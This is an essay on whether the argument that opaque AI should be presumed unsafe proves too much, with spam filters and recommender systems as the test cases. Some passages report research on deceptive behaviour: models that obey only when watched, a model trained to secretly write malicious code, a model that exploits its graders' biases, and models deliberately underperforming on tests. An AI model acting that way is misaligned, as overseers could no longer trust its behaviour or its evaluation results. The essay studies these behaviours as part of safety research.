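# Does the argument from opacity prove too much? Spam filters, recommender systems and the burden of showing that AI is safe

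## Opacity, burdens of proof and arguments that prove too much

The argument from opacity is an argument for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that because nobody, including the people who built it, can look inside a trained model and work out what it will do, the model should count as unsafe until its developer has shown otherwise. Critics reply that spam filters are just as opaque, and so are recommender systems, the software that ranks posts, videos or products for each user by predicted response. Almost nobody wants to keep these out of use until their makers have proved them safe. The critics conclude that the argument proves too much, because it works equally well against a spam filter, and that opacity alone cannot justify presuming a model unsafe.

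Advocates of the rule mostly have in mind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But the argument's premises don't refer to capability, so critics can object that it proves too much.

### How a model comes to be opaque

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, a programmer can find the line responsible and usually say why it is there. A trained model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights, and nobody writes those. Developers choose the general shape of the function, collect examples, and write a formula, the loss, that scores how wrong the model's outputs are. They start from more or less random weights and then run one step over and over: feed in some examples, compute the loss, work out for each weight whether a small increase would raise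 or lower it, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. With *w* for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for a small step size, the step is

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*), the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. After enough repetitions the model does its job, whether that is sorting mail or continuing a sentence, and the developers have a file of numbers. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a hypothetical frontier model with a trillion of them. Anyone who holds such a file can read every number in it. No number comes with a note of what it is for.

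Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three kinds of opacity, using spam filters, credit scoring and search engines as cases. The first is secrecy, when a company or state does not disclose how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, which leaves most people unable to read the code even when it is public. The third comes from machine learning itself, because optimisation over a vast number of dimensions does not match the way people reason and explain things to one another. Disclosure solves the first problem and hiring an expert solves the second, but the third remains even when the expert has full access to the system.

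The argument from opacity concerns only the mismatch. A trained model is opaque in this sense if people cannot work out its behaviour even with full access to its code and weights. Developers can still learn about such a model by running it on thousands of inputs and recording what it does, but they cannot deduce from the weights how it will behave on inputs they never tried. Opacity presumably also comes in degrees, which is why Burrell's audit of a spam filter matters to the critics' case.

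### Burden, standard, presumption and timing

The rule "unsafe until shown otherwise" has at least four parts, and people who agree about one often disagree about the others. The law of evidence is a good place to separate them because, as Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, a court has to decide one way or the other however unclear the evidence is.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* describes the simplest version of the burden of proof, in which a plaintiff who has the burden loses if there is no evidence that the disputed event happened, and a defendant who has it loses unless there is evidence that the event did not happen. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever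 decides, or lose the issue. The two can fall on different parties. A murder defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. A law on AI could divide the burdens in the same way, by requiring developers to hand over their test results and a regulator to prove danger. Advocates of the argument from opacity want a heavier "safety burden", which is the duty to produce evidence that a system is safe and to bear the consequence if the evidence falls short.

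One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that courts often place a burden on the side with better access to the facts. This reasoning is straightforward when a company keeps secrets. It is weaker when the model itself is opaque, because the developer cannot read the weights any better than the regulator can. The developer does, however, have the model, the training data and the computers needed for testing.

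A separate question is the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts ask whether any reasonable doubt of guilt remains. Ross treats the choice of standard as a balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A stricter standard leads to fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let *p* be the probability of guilt. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting only if 10(1 − *p*) < *p*, so *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. (Ross gives the figure as 90.) With AI, the two mistakes are keeping a safe system out of use and allowing a dangerous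 one into use, and the standard ought to depend on how bad each would be.

The standard of proof is separate from the definition of safety, though the two are easy to confuse. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. That threshold defines "safe enough", but it doesn't specify how sure a reviewer must be that the system falls below it.

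Under a presumption of safety, people may use a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Under the unsafe-until-shown default, nobody may use the system, or in some versions build it, until the developer has shown that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is plentiful and points one way, but to different decisions when it is missing or evenly balanced. Opacity makes missing evidence more likely, because nobody can fill the gaps in the tests by reading the weights.

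Prakken and Sartor point out that when a party fails to meet a burden of persuasion, the person deciding remains unconvinced that the claim is true, but need not be convinced that it is false. Similarly, if models are treated as unsafe until shown to be safe, a model that fails has not been shown to be safe, but it may be harmless. This default is a rule about how to act in ignorance, so one can support it without believing that any particular model is dangerous.

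The burden of proof also depends partly on timing. If the law waits until harm has occurred, the injured party normally sues and carries the burden. The United States Supreme Court began from that default in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education dispute covered in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005). The statute did not allocate the burden, so the risk of failing to prove a claim stayed with whoever brought it. Makers of nuclear plants and aircraft instead prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Decision-makers consult it before they build, buy, license or deploy the system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Their own sketch for AI is an inability argument, which rests on the system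 being incapable of the harm. They add that a safety case might also inform the decision whether to begin training. At that stage the model has no weights to examine, so the evidence has to come from plans, earlier models and forecasts, including forecasts of the new model's opacity.

These choices interact. Suppose testing leaves a competent reviewer 80 per cent confident that a model is safe. If the developer must show that the model is more likely than not to be safe, the model goes into use. If the developer must meet a 90 per cent standard, the same evidence is not enough and the model stays out of use. If a regulator must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it goes into use again. Someone who proposes to "presume AI unsafe" has therefore said little until they specify a standard and a stage.

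### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much when its premises equally support another conclusion that the parties to the dispute reject. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an example. Someone claims that atheism is untenable because no one can prove that God does not exist. But no one can prove that Bigfoot does not exist either, so the same reasoning would make disbelief in Bigfoot untenable. Few people will accept that conclusion, so the reasoning must be flawed. The critics test the argument from opacity in the same way, by replacing "frontier models" with "spam filters".

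*Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) treats the objection that an argument proves too much as an analogy between two arguments, which succeed or fail together only if every element that matters to one has a counterpart in the other. The objection to the argument from opacity therefore requires spam filters and recommender systems to be as opaque as frontier models. If they are not, the objection does not refute the argument about frontier models.

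The charge of proving too much also needs a consequence that the original arguer would reject, as one of Alexander's readers observed in the comments under the post. It is no use telling a Marxist that his argument would also condemn private property, since he already condemns it. An advocate of AI regulation who would be glad to see recommender systems regulated is in much the same position.

If the parity holds and everybody rejects the consequence, what the critics have shown depends on what they mean by saying that the argument proves too much. Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, argued that people who make this charge may mean at least three different things. They may take the argument to be valid, in which case a false conclusion in the parallel argument means that one of its premises is false. Here the premise to doubt would be the general principle that whatever is opaque should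 count as unsafe. They may instead accept the premises and deny that the conclusion follows. Or they may mean only that the premises support the conclusion without establishing it. Critics who mean this grant that opacity is a reason for caution but deny that it is enough to show that a system is unsafe.

An argument whose stated premises all look true can still rest on a false premise that nobody has stated. Juthe takes his example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was attacking a moral argument for the existence of God. Roughly, the argument is that what I have most reason to do is always both what secures my own happiness and what morality requires, that the two would sometimes diverge without a moral government of the universe, and that such a government therefore exists. Mackie imagined a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must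 withdraw or perish, that it must not do either, and that the enemy is therefore not advancing in overwhelming strength. The general is obviously wrong to let his view of what he ought to do settle a question of fact, and anyone who accepts the moral argument makes the same mistake. On Juthe's account, the parallel proves that the moral argument has a faulty hidden premise even if nobody manages to formulate it.

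As Juthe says, this method refutes an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. God may exist even though the argument about atheism fails, and frontier models may deserve to be presumed unsafe until shown to be safe, for reasons unrelated to opacity. Another Slate Star Codex reader borrowed a distinction from the book *Good and Real* between invalidating an argument, which means finding the step that fails, and countering it, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion. A firm rebuttal requires both. The spam-filter objection alone does neither, since it shows that some step fails but not which one.

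An advocate of the argument from opacity has three replies. The first is to deny that the argument applies equally to spam filters and frontier models. One reader drew a similar distinction between Bigfoot and a deity, arguing that investigators can test alleged hairs and footprints but have no such test for a deity. For AI, the advocate would have to show that people can work out what a spam filter will do better than they can with a frontier model. Even if the reply is sound, it loses some persuasive force because, as another reader complained, a subtle distinction offered in reply to a quick objection tends to look like an excuse.

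She can also accept the consequence and say that spam filters ought to bear a safety burden too. Philosophers say that one man's modus ponens (the premises are true, so the conclusion is) is another man's modus tollens (the conclusion is false, so a premise is), a saying Gwern Branwen examines in *One Man's Modus Ponens*. Logic alone does not settle who is right, but premises that entail a conclusion cannot jointly be more probable than it is. Someone who gives only a 5 per cent chance to the claim that spam filters should bear a safety burden can therefore give at most 5 per cent to the premises taken together, while someone who gives it 60 per cent is under much less pressure to doubt them. The figure will depend on how much evidence the burden requires, since a page of test results is far easier to produce than a safety case for a nuclear plant.

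The advocate can instead add a premise, so that opacity justifies the default only in combination with another condition. The default's trigger is the full condition under which it applies to a given system. To answer the critics, the added condition must be true of frontier models and false of spam filters. It also needs independent support, since anyone can escape a counterexample by writing an exception for it. But if the new condition would justify the default equally well for a system that people understood completely, the argument no longer depends on opacity.

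## The argument from opacity as its advocates state it

### Three premises and a spam filter

Written out in full, the argument from opacity has three premises:

1. Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained model what it will do.
2. A system that nobody can check by inspection earns no presumption of safety.
3. The developer of a system with no presumption of safety must show that it is safe before anyone may use it.

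It follows that the developer of any trained model must show that it is safe before anyone may use it, which is the unsafe-until-shown default. Let O(*x*) mean that nobody can tell by inspection what *x* will do, P(*x*) that *x* has a presumption of safety, and B(*x*) that the developer of *x* bears the safety burden. For a frontier model *m*, the argument is then

O(*m*); O(*x*) → ¬P(*x*); ¬P(*x*) → B(*x*); therefore B(*m*)

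The two rules in the middle hold for every *x*, whatever it can do. So the critics put a spam filter, *s*, in place of *m*. If O(*s*) is true, then so is B(*s*), which the critics consider absurd.

This objection needs premise 1 to be true of both spam filters and frontier models. Some opponents of AI regulation instead deny premise 1. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that researchers who study the problem at the leading AI companies flatly contradicted the firm.

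The spam filter is therefore a counterexample to one of the two general rules. Premise 2 is more likely to be the false one, because it has two readings. On the narrow reading, inspecting the system gives nobody a reason to presume it safe. That is hard to dispute, but there may be other reasons, such as a long record of ordinary use or the small amount of harm the system could do. On the broad reading, nothing else gives anyone a reason either. The argument needs the broad reading to reach premise 3, but the spam filter makes that reading hard to believe.

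Premise 3 is also open to doubt. A legislature could withdraw the presumption of safety without treating a system as unsafe until shown to be safe. It could split the burdens of production and persuasion between developer and regulator, or it could let people use the system and make the developer pay for any harm. Someone could therefore agree that spam filters deserve no presumption of safety and still deny that their makers should have to prove anything in advance.

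Premise 2 also fits badly with existing law. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, an online discussion, says people can readily explain why planes, bridges and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) behave as they do, but not why trained models, plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs do. Yet drug companies must run trials before they sell a drug, while a nursery can generally sell a new rose without any. Among the artefacts that people understand, a new airliner needs certification before it carries passengers, but most ordinary software needs none. So regulators impose the burden on some systems that people understand and spare some that they don't. An advocate can answer that regulators impose the burden on the wrong systems, but she then has to argue for premise 2 rather than appeal to common practice.

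Some writers who appeal to opacity combine it with the size of the possible harm, and some use it to decide who should produce the evidence. The spam-filter objection is aimed at anyone who thinks opacity is enough by itself.

### Opacity plus stakes

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, want developers of high-risk AI to present positive evidence that they are keeping risks below ceilings set by a regulator. The absence of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Part of their case rests on opacity. Citing an international standard on risk management, they say that poor understanding of any aspect of a system is itself a source of risk. They illustrate the point with the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the seals in the booster rockets and leaked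 past them without causing a catastrophe. Feynman wrote that this was "no guarantee that it will not the next time, unless it is completely understood".

Feynman's remark supports the broad reading of premise 2. If a good record is no guarantee of safety when nobody understands the system, then a spam filter's years of ordinary use do not justify presuming it is safe. But the premise leaves out that engineers had already seen the shuttle's seals depart from their design, and that there were people on board. By contrast, if a spam filter fails worse than it ever has before, the likely result seems to be more lost mail.

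Wasil and colleagues do not apply their rule to spam filters anyway. A footnote restricts it to highly capable systems that present societal-scale risks, and they repeat the restriction when they compare their approach with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also covers smaller and lower-impact systems. They then attach the burden to eight categories of risk, each with an example of a ceiling that a regulator might set:

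| Illustrative ceiling | Risk categories in Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock from automation |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI |

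A single model could pose all eight risks and would be equally opaque in each case, yet the strictest ceiling is one hundredth of the loosest, so opacity cannot explain the difference. Severity explains some of it, but not consistently. The loss-of-control category includes human extinction, yet it has the same ceiling as a cyberattack, even though a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Wasil and colleagues offer the numbers only as illustrations and don't say whether a ceiling applies per year, per model or over some other span.

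Opacity matters more when Wasil and colleagues turn to what would count as evidence. They accept evidence from a model's outputs, from its internals and from the way its developers trained it. For the internals, they suggest testing whether developers can predict what the model will do in new situations. A harder test uses two models, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained to follow them only when it infers that an evaluator is paying attention. The developers must tell the two apart on inputs where their outputs are identical, which they could do only with tools that read the internals. Wasil and colleagues concede that research of this kind had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

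In symbols, their rule is closer to O(*x*) ∧ H(*x*) → B(*x*), where H(*x*) means that *x* could do harm on a societal scale. Under this rule, substituting a spam filter *s* yields an absurd conclusion only if H(*s*) is also true. However, the rule may not need O(*x*), since their precedents for demanding evidence of safety include nuclear power and infants' cribs, and cribs are not opaque.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts the stakes first. It opposes the practice of having outside evaluators test a model for danger and presuming it safe if they find none. It gives three reasons for making developers of frontier models prove safety instead. The possible loss, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, is far larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Tests may never become good enough to catch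 all or nearly all of the dangers, especially if a model has incentives to hide them. And developers have more money, expertise and access than auditors.

The worry about tests comes closest to a worry about opacity, since people who could read a model's weights would depend less on testing it. But understanding a model's decision-making appears only in a footnote of the post, as one example of what might show that a model is safe. Opacity there makes the burden of showing safety hard to meet, but it isn't the reason for imposing that burden.

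The same footnote refers to confidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and one reader objected that a rule with that standard would amount to a ban on AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The reader expected that if regulators did not enforce the rule literally, they would either demand thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce or accept proof of something narrow, such as that the model never outputs a racial slur.

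This is a serious problem for the bare argument. If only inspection can establish safety, opacity creates a burden that nobody can meet, for spam filters as much as for frontier models. Another reader suggested speaking of a burden of evidence, and supposed that in practice a developer would report having put a certain amount of effort into trying to make the model misbehave without finding problems. A developer can meet that burden. It is also close to the practice that the post set out to replace, except that the developer now looks for problems and the model stays out of use if nobody does.

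The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accepted the harsher result. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he told senators that providers must show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before they deploy or sell them, and added: "If that's not possible, so be it." But in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that December, he called "safe" too ill-defined a requirement for now. He proposed instead that developers prove, at a minimum, that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people.

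In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) come closer to treating ignorance as a reason to stop. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. They point out that developers do not know what their systems can do before testing them, and sometimes not even afterwards. In a typical test, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. The inference is sound only if the evaluators have thought of every route to harm, if a model that fails the simpler task must also fail the dangerous one, and if they have got the model to show everything it can do.

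Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is a human misusing the model, since they can consult experts who know what human attackers could do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human has considered or deliberately underperform. They would still have regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. For today's frontier models, that comes close to the ban that the reader of the 2023 post feared. But they are writing about catastrophic harm, and they require very high confidence in the assumptions only for high-risk systems.

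Others start from opacity but ask for much less. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), argued that many of the risks of generative AI are ultimately consequences of opacity. People who cannot see a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour well, so they struggle to rule it out. He also noted that opacity hides evidence of danger. Nobody can catch a model thinking deceitfully, so neither those who fear such thoughts nor those who dismiss them have proof, which is why the choice of default matters.

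Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called total ignorance of how a system works "basically unacceptable", but he was writing about future systems with great autonomy and a central place in the economy and national security. He proposed more research into models' internals, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to gain time. He did not propose treating systems as unsafe until they are shown to be safe. He thought it was too early even to require companies to examine models' internals, because it was not clear what such a law should require. His position shows that someone can take opacity very seriously without accepting premise 3, but it is weak evidence that the burden of showing safety is unnecessary, because his company would be among those bearing it.

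Yudkowsky and Soares draw a far more drastic conclusion from similar observations. *Resources for Chapter 2*, another page of their supplement, describes AI systems as "grown" and unlike handcrafted software. But their conclusion is about AI that surpasses people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that humanity would by default lose control of such a system. A reviewer for Lawfare found that the case for extinction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. A critic could accept that every trained model is opaque and still dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's answers to all three.

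### Opacity and who should produce the evidence

Opacity can also affect how developers and regulators divide the work of making AI safe. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with rules that tell developers which tests to run or which safeguards to install. Regulators can write good rules of that sort only if experts know what reliably makes a system safe. Buhl and colleagues doubt that experts know this for frontier AI, partly because nobody understands its mechanisms. It therefore makes sense to let developers choose their methods and argue that those methods are enough. Developers also tend to learn about their models earlier than regulators do, and some of what they know is hard to pass on.

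This reasoning implies that the developer should produce the evidence, but it doesn't settle what happens if the evidence is poor. Buhl and colleagues mention an arrangement in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot block deployment. In the legal terms used earlier, that is a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. Applied to a spam filter, the same reasoning implies that if anyone has to produce evidence about the filter, its maker should, which few people would find absurd. Buhl and colleagues also think safety cases work best where the risk is high and the developers are few and well funded, and spam filters do not obviously meet those conditions.

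### Who holds the bare argument

Some proposals do cover spam filters. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration quotes a framework from three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, under which "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". A commercial spam filter is an AI offering, so critics can fairly ask whether its maker should have to prove it harmless too. But the groups' stated reason is that the alternatives are trusting companies' good will, auditing products already on the market, or leaving proof to underfunded agencies and injured users. That reason doesn't depend on opacity, since it would apply equally to a program whose code a regulator could read in full.

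Russell's proposal is also broad. His July testimony proposed basic requirements for *all* AI systems, so a spam filter would have to meet them too. It could presumably do so easily, since it has no evident means of copying itself or breaking into other computers. Russell would not be embarrassed that the requirements cover recommender systems, since he already regards those as harmful. He calls them "very simple algorithms" but thinks they learn to manipulate people in pursuit of clicks. He considers language models worse in one respect, because nobody knows what objectives they have acquired.

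At the end of the same testimony, Russell described an even wider default, in which computers would run only software known to be safe. Software would eventually carry its own proof of safety for the hardware to check. At first, a signature from an authorised producer might do. This rule would cover payroll programs as well as spam filters. But Russell proposed it because malicious people might deliberately release dangerous AI. Opacity would make the proof harder to write, though the requirement would apply to transparent programs too.

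None of these writers argues from opacity alone that AI should be presumed unsafe until shown to be safe. That argument is easier to find in summaries of their views. Within a few lines, Koch's column *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* moves from the point that AI systems are "grown" rather than designed, to an example of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal child, to Russell's call for "proof of safety". A hurried reader could conclude that systems need such proof simply because nobody designed them, and the spam filter is a good objection to that conclusion.

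The spam filter objection is weaker against Russell. Koch also reports that Russell wants developers to show that the risk of losing control of a system is below a set threshold, and that he compares this with the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that people accept for the sake of the benefits. In an interview for NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he similarly urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. For the objection to work against this proposal, critics would have to show that the threshold would keep ordinary spam filters out of use, and it is hard to see how a program that sorts mail would fail a test about losing control.

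## Whether spam filters and recommender systems are as opaque as frontier models

The spam-filter objection depends on the claim that spam filters and recommender systems are as opaque as frontier models. That was plainly untrue of the filter Jenna Burrell audited in 2016. It is much closer to the truth for the filters and recommenders that large companies run now, although their inner workings have changed far more than the kinds of output they produce.

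### A filter that Burrell could read

Burrell's filter was a teaching exercise, much simpler than a commercial one. It worked from a list of 1,899 words. For each email, the program noted which of those words appeared. A linear support vector machine, a method that learns one weight per word from examples of spam and legitimate mail, then added up the weights of the words present. If *x*ⱼ is 1 when word *j* appears and 0 when it does not, *w*ⱼ is the word's weight and *b* is a constant, the email's score is

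*s*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₈₉₉*x*₁₈₉₉

and a high enough score sends the email to the spam folder. The word "our" had a weight of 0.50. "Nigeria" had a weight of about −0.002.

The filter did not penalise people for mentioning Nigeria, a country many associate with a well-known kind of email fraud. The weight for "Nigeria" is very slightly negative, so the word moves an email towards the inbox, though it would take some 250 words of that weight to offset a single "our". Adding a word always changes the score by that word's weight, whatever else the email contains. The word therefore has the same effect on the score of every possible email, and nobody has to test any of the more than 10⁵⁷¹ combinations of the 1,899 words to confirm it.

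The weights were less help in explaining why the filter flagged a particular email. Someone can reproduce the decision exactly from the email's words and their weights, but the result is a sum of many small numbers, in which "our" counts for more than words that look far more suspicious. The weight on "our" reflects a correlation in the training mail, so a sender can't learn from it what is wrong with writing "our". The weight on "Nigeria" is harmless, but other words common in honest Nigerian mail may still count against the sender.

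Still, the argument from opacity is about whether people can work out what a model will do, and with Burrell's filter they can. They may not be able to explain its decisions in terms they would use themselves, but they can predict each decision and prove general facts about all of them. The argument's first premise is that nobody can tell by inspection what a trained model will do. If every spam filter were like Burrell's, that premise would be false of spam filters, and the advocate could dismiss the objection.

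### How companies filter and recommend now

A filter with a fixed word list is easy to fool. Spammers' tricks include invisible characters, padding with innocent keywords, and homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but that a computer treats as different (Google, 2023). For example, "our" spelled with a Cyrillic "о" isn't on Burrell's list.

Google rebuilt part of Gmail's spam classifier to resist such tricks. A small neural network called RETVec, with about 200,000 parameters, turns the characters of each word into numbers. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, then classifies the message. Google reported that replacing the previous text-processing component with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38 per cent, cut false positives by 19.4 per cent and reduced the model's use of specialised processors by 83 per cent. It did not give the Transformer's size,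 but said that RETVec had allowed engineers to shrink it.

In another account, Google says that Gmail combines machine learning with hand-written rules and other protections, and that together they block more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Engineers can read the rules, but a Transformer has no single weight for "Nigeria" that an auditor could look up, because the effect of a word depends on the rest of the message. To find out whether the word makes the classifier more likely to mark a message as spam, an auditor would have to compare the scores of a great many messages with and without it, and even then she would know only about messages like those she had tested.

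Recommenders have changed in a similar way. For about a decade, large platforms built them around features that engineers had designed by hand, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic. People could at least see what information the model used, even if they couldn't follow what it did with it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, describes a model that replaces most of those features with the raw sequence of a user's actions. It learns to predict what the user will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Meta deployed such models on a platform with billions of users. In online experiments comparing the old and new systems, the new ranking model improved the main measure of engagement by 12.4 per cent.

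These models have up to 1.5 trillion parameters, whereas the older design stopped improving at about 200 billion. Zhai and colleagues put the computation used for their largest models over a year close to the totals for training the language models GPT-3 and Llama 2. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, GPT-3 comes out at

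6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so a leading recommender in 2024 was roughly level with a language model that was already several years old.

Parameter counts make recommenders look larger than this. Most of a big recommender's parameters sit in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each item, such as a post, a video or a user. Zhai and colleagues give the example of ten billion items with 512 numbers each, which comes to 5.12 trillion parameters in the tables alone. A single prediction needs only a tiny share of the rows. Meta (2026) reports that GEM, the model behind ad recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, has trillions of parameters in such tables but only billions in the networks that process them. Meta trains GEM on several thousand of the latest graphics processors and increased the computation fourfold in twelve months, but it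 doesn't publish the total.

The parameter count in the title of *Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters*, a paper on recommenders with very long user histories, is weak evidence that anyone has built something harder to understand than a frontier model. Many recommenders are much smaller. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a model with 126 million parameters in use on a large music platform.

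The closest relative of a frontier model among recommenders may be the one that the social network X uses. According to the trade publication PPC Land, X released the code on January 19, 2026. The system first retrieves candidate posts from millions of items, and a Transformer then ranks a smaller set of them. X (2026) adapted the Transformer in its sample code from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For each post *p* and user *u*, the model estimates the probability of several kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply, and the system combines them into a weighted sum:

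score(*u*, *p*) = Σₖ *v*ₖ · P(engagement *k* | *u*, *p*)

Anyone who has the weights *v*ₖ can see how much X values a reply compared with a like, but the formula doesn't show why the model expects a particular user to reply to a particular post. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann points out that earlier versions of X's recommendation code showed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that compared Republican posts with Democratic ones. Because a Transformer now selects the posts, he finds the new code less transparent than it might seem. Such a preference could now be spread across the model's weights, and reading the code would not reveal it. Stuart Russell's 2023 description of recommenders as "very simple algorithms"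 fits these systems badly, unless he meant only that the goal of getting clicks is simple.

### What researchers can read inside a language model

The parity claim also depends on how opaque frontier models are, and researchers have made some progress in interpreting them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

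A language model handles text one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer of the network reads and alters. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns the vector into a score for each token that could come next. Vectors in the middle layers have no such ready translation into words, and the lens supplies one. The researchers measured how a small change in the vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final vector at the same position and at each later position *t*′. They averaged the result over positions and over a thousand sample texts:

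*J*ℓ = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ]

To read a vector from layer ℓ, they multiply it by *J*ℓ, rescale it and apply *W*. This produces a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to use, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to bring up a concept from how it uses that concept in a particular text.

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified search results as a prompt injection, which is an attempt to slip instructions to a model through the material it reads. In safety tests the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's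 output.

Two of the experiments come close to Wasil and colleagues' harder test, which is to tell a sincerely obedient model from one that obeys only when watched. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code and found "secretly" and "trick" among the readings. In another model, trained to exploit biases in the models that graded it, they found "reward" and "bias". This is the kind of evidence that Wasil and colleagues said was missing. But Gurnee and colleagues knew that both models had been trained to misbehave, which makes suspicious words easier to recognise. A developer who finds no such words in a new model cannot conclude that it has no bad tendencies.

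Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the lens's limits. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Most of the features the model represents lie outside the part the lens describes. When the researchers suppressed the part it does describe, the model could still write fluently and draw many inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between people's deliberate thoughts and the brain's unnoticed work of keeping the body upright. If the comparison is fair, the lens shows some of the model's equivalent of deliberate thought and little of its other processing. Nobody can yet use the lens to deduce how a model will behave on an untried input.

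Even so, frontier models may be the best studied of the systems the critics compare. Others have also taken up the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. By contrast, Meta and Zhai et al. describe their recommenders mainly by prediction quality and speed, as one would expect from companies mostly concerned with whether the system works.

Language models are also easier to study because their outputs are words. A similar lens for X's ranking model would presumably translate its inner states into likes and replies, and one for a model that predicts the next video would produce a list of videos. A researcher would learn much less from either. It is quite possible that people understand the inner workings of a large recommender less well than those of a frontier model, which would make the critics' case stronger than if the two were equally opaque.

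### Four questions about opacity

A model can be opaque in several ways, depending on what someone wants to know about it. The answers below assume full access to the model, so they leave aside secrecy, which Burrell treats as a separate kind of opacity. The answers for Gmail's filter and the recommenders are based on their published designs.

| Question | Burrell's filter | Gmail's filter | Large recommender | Frontier language model |
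|---|---|---|---|---|
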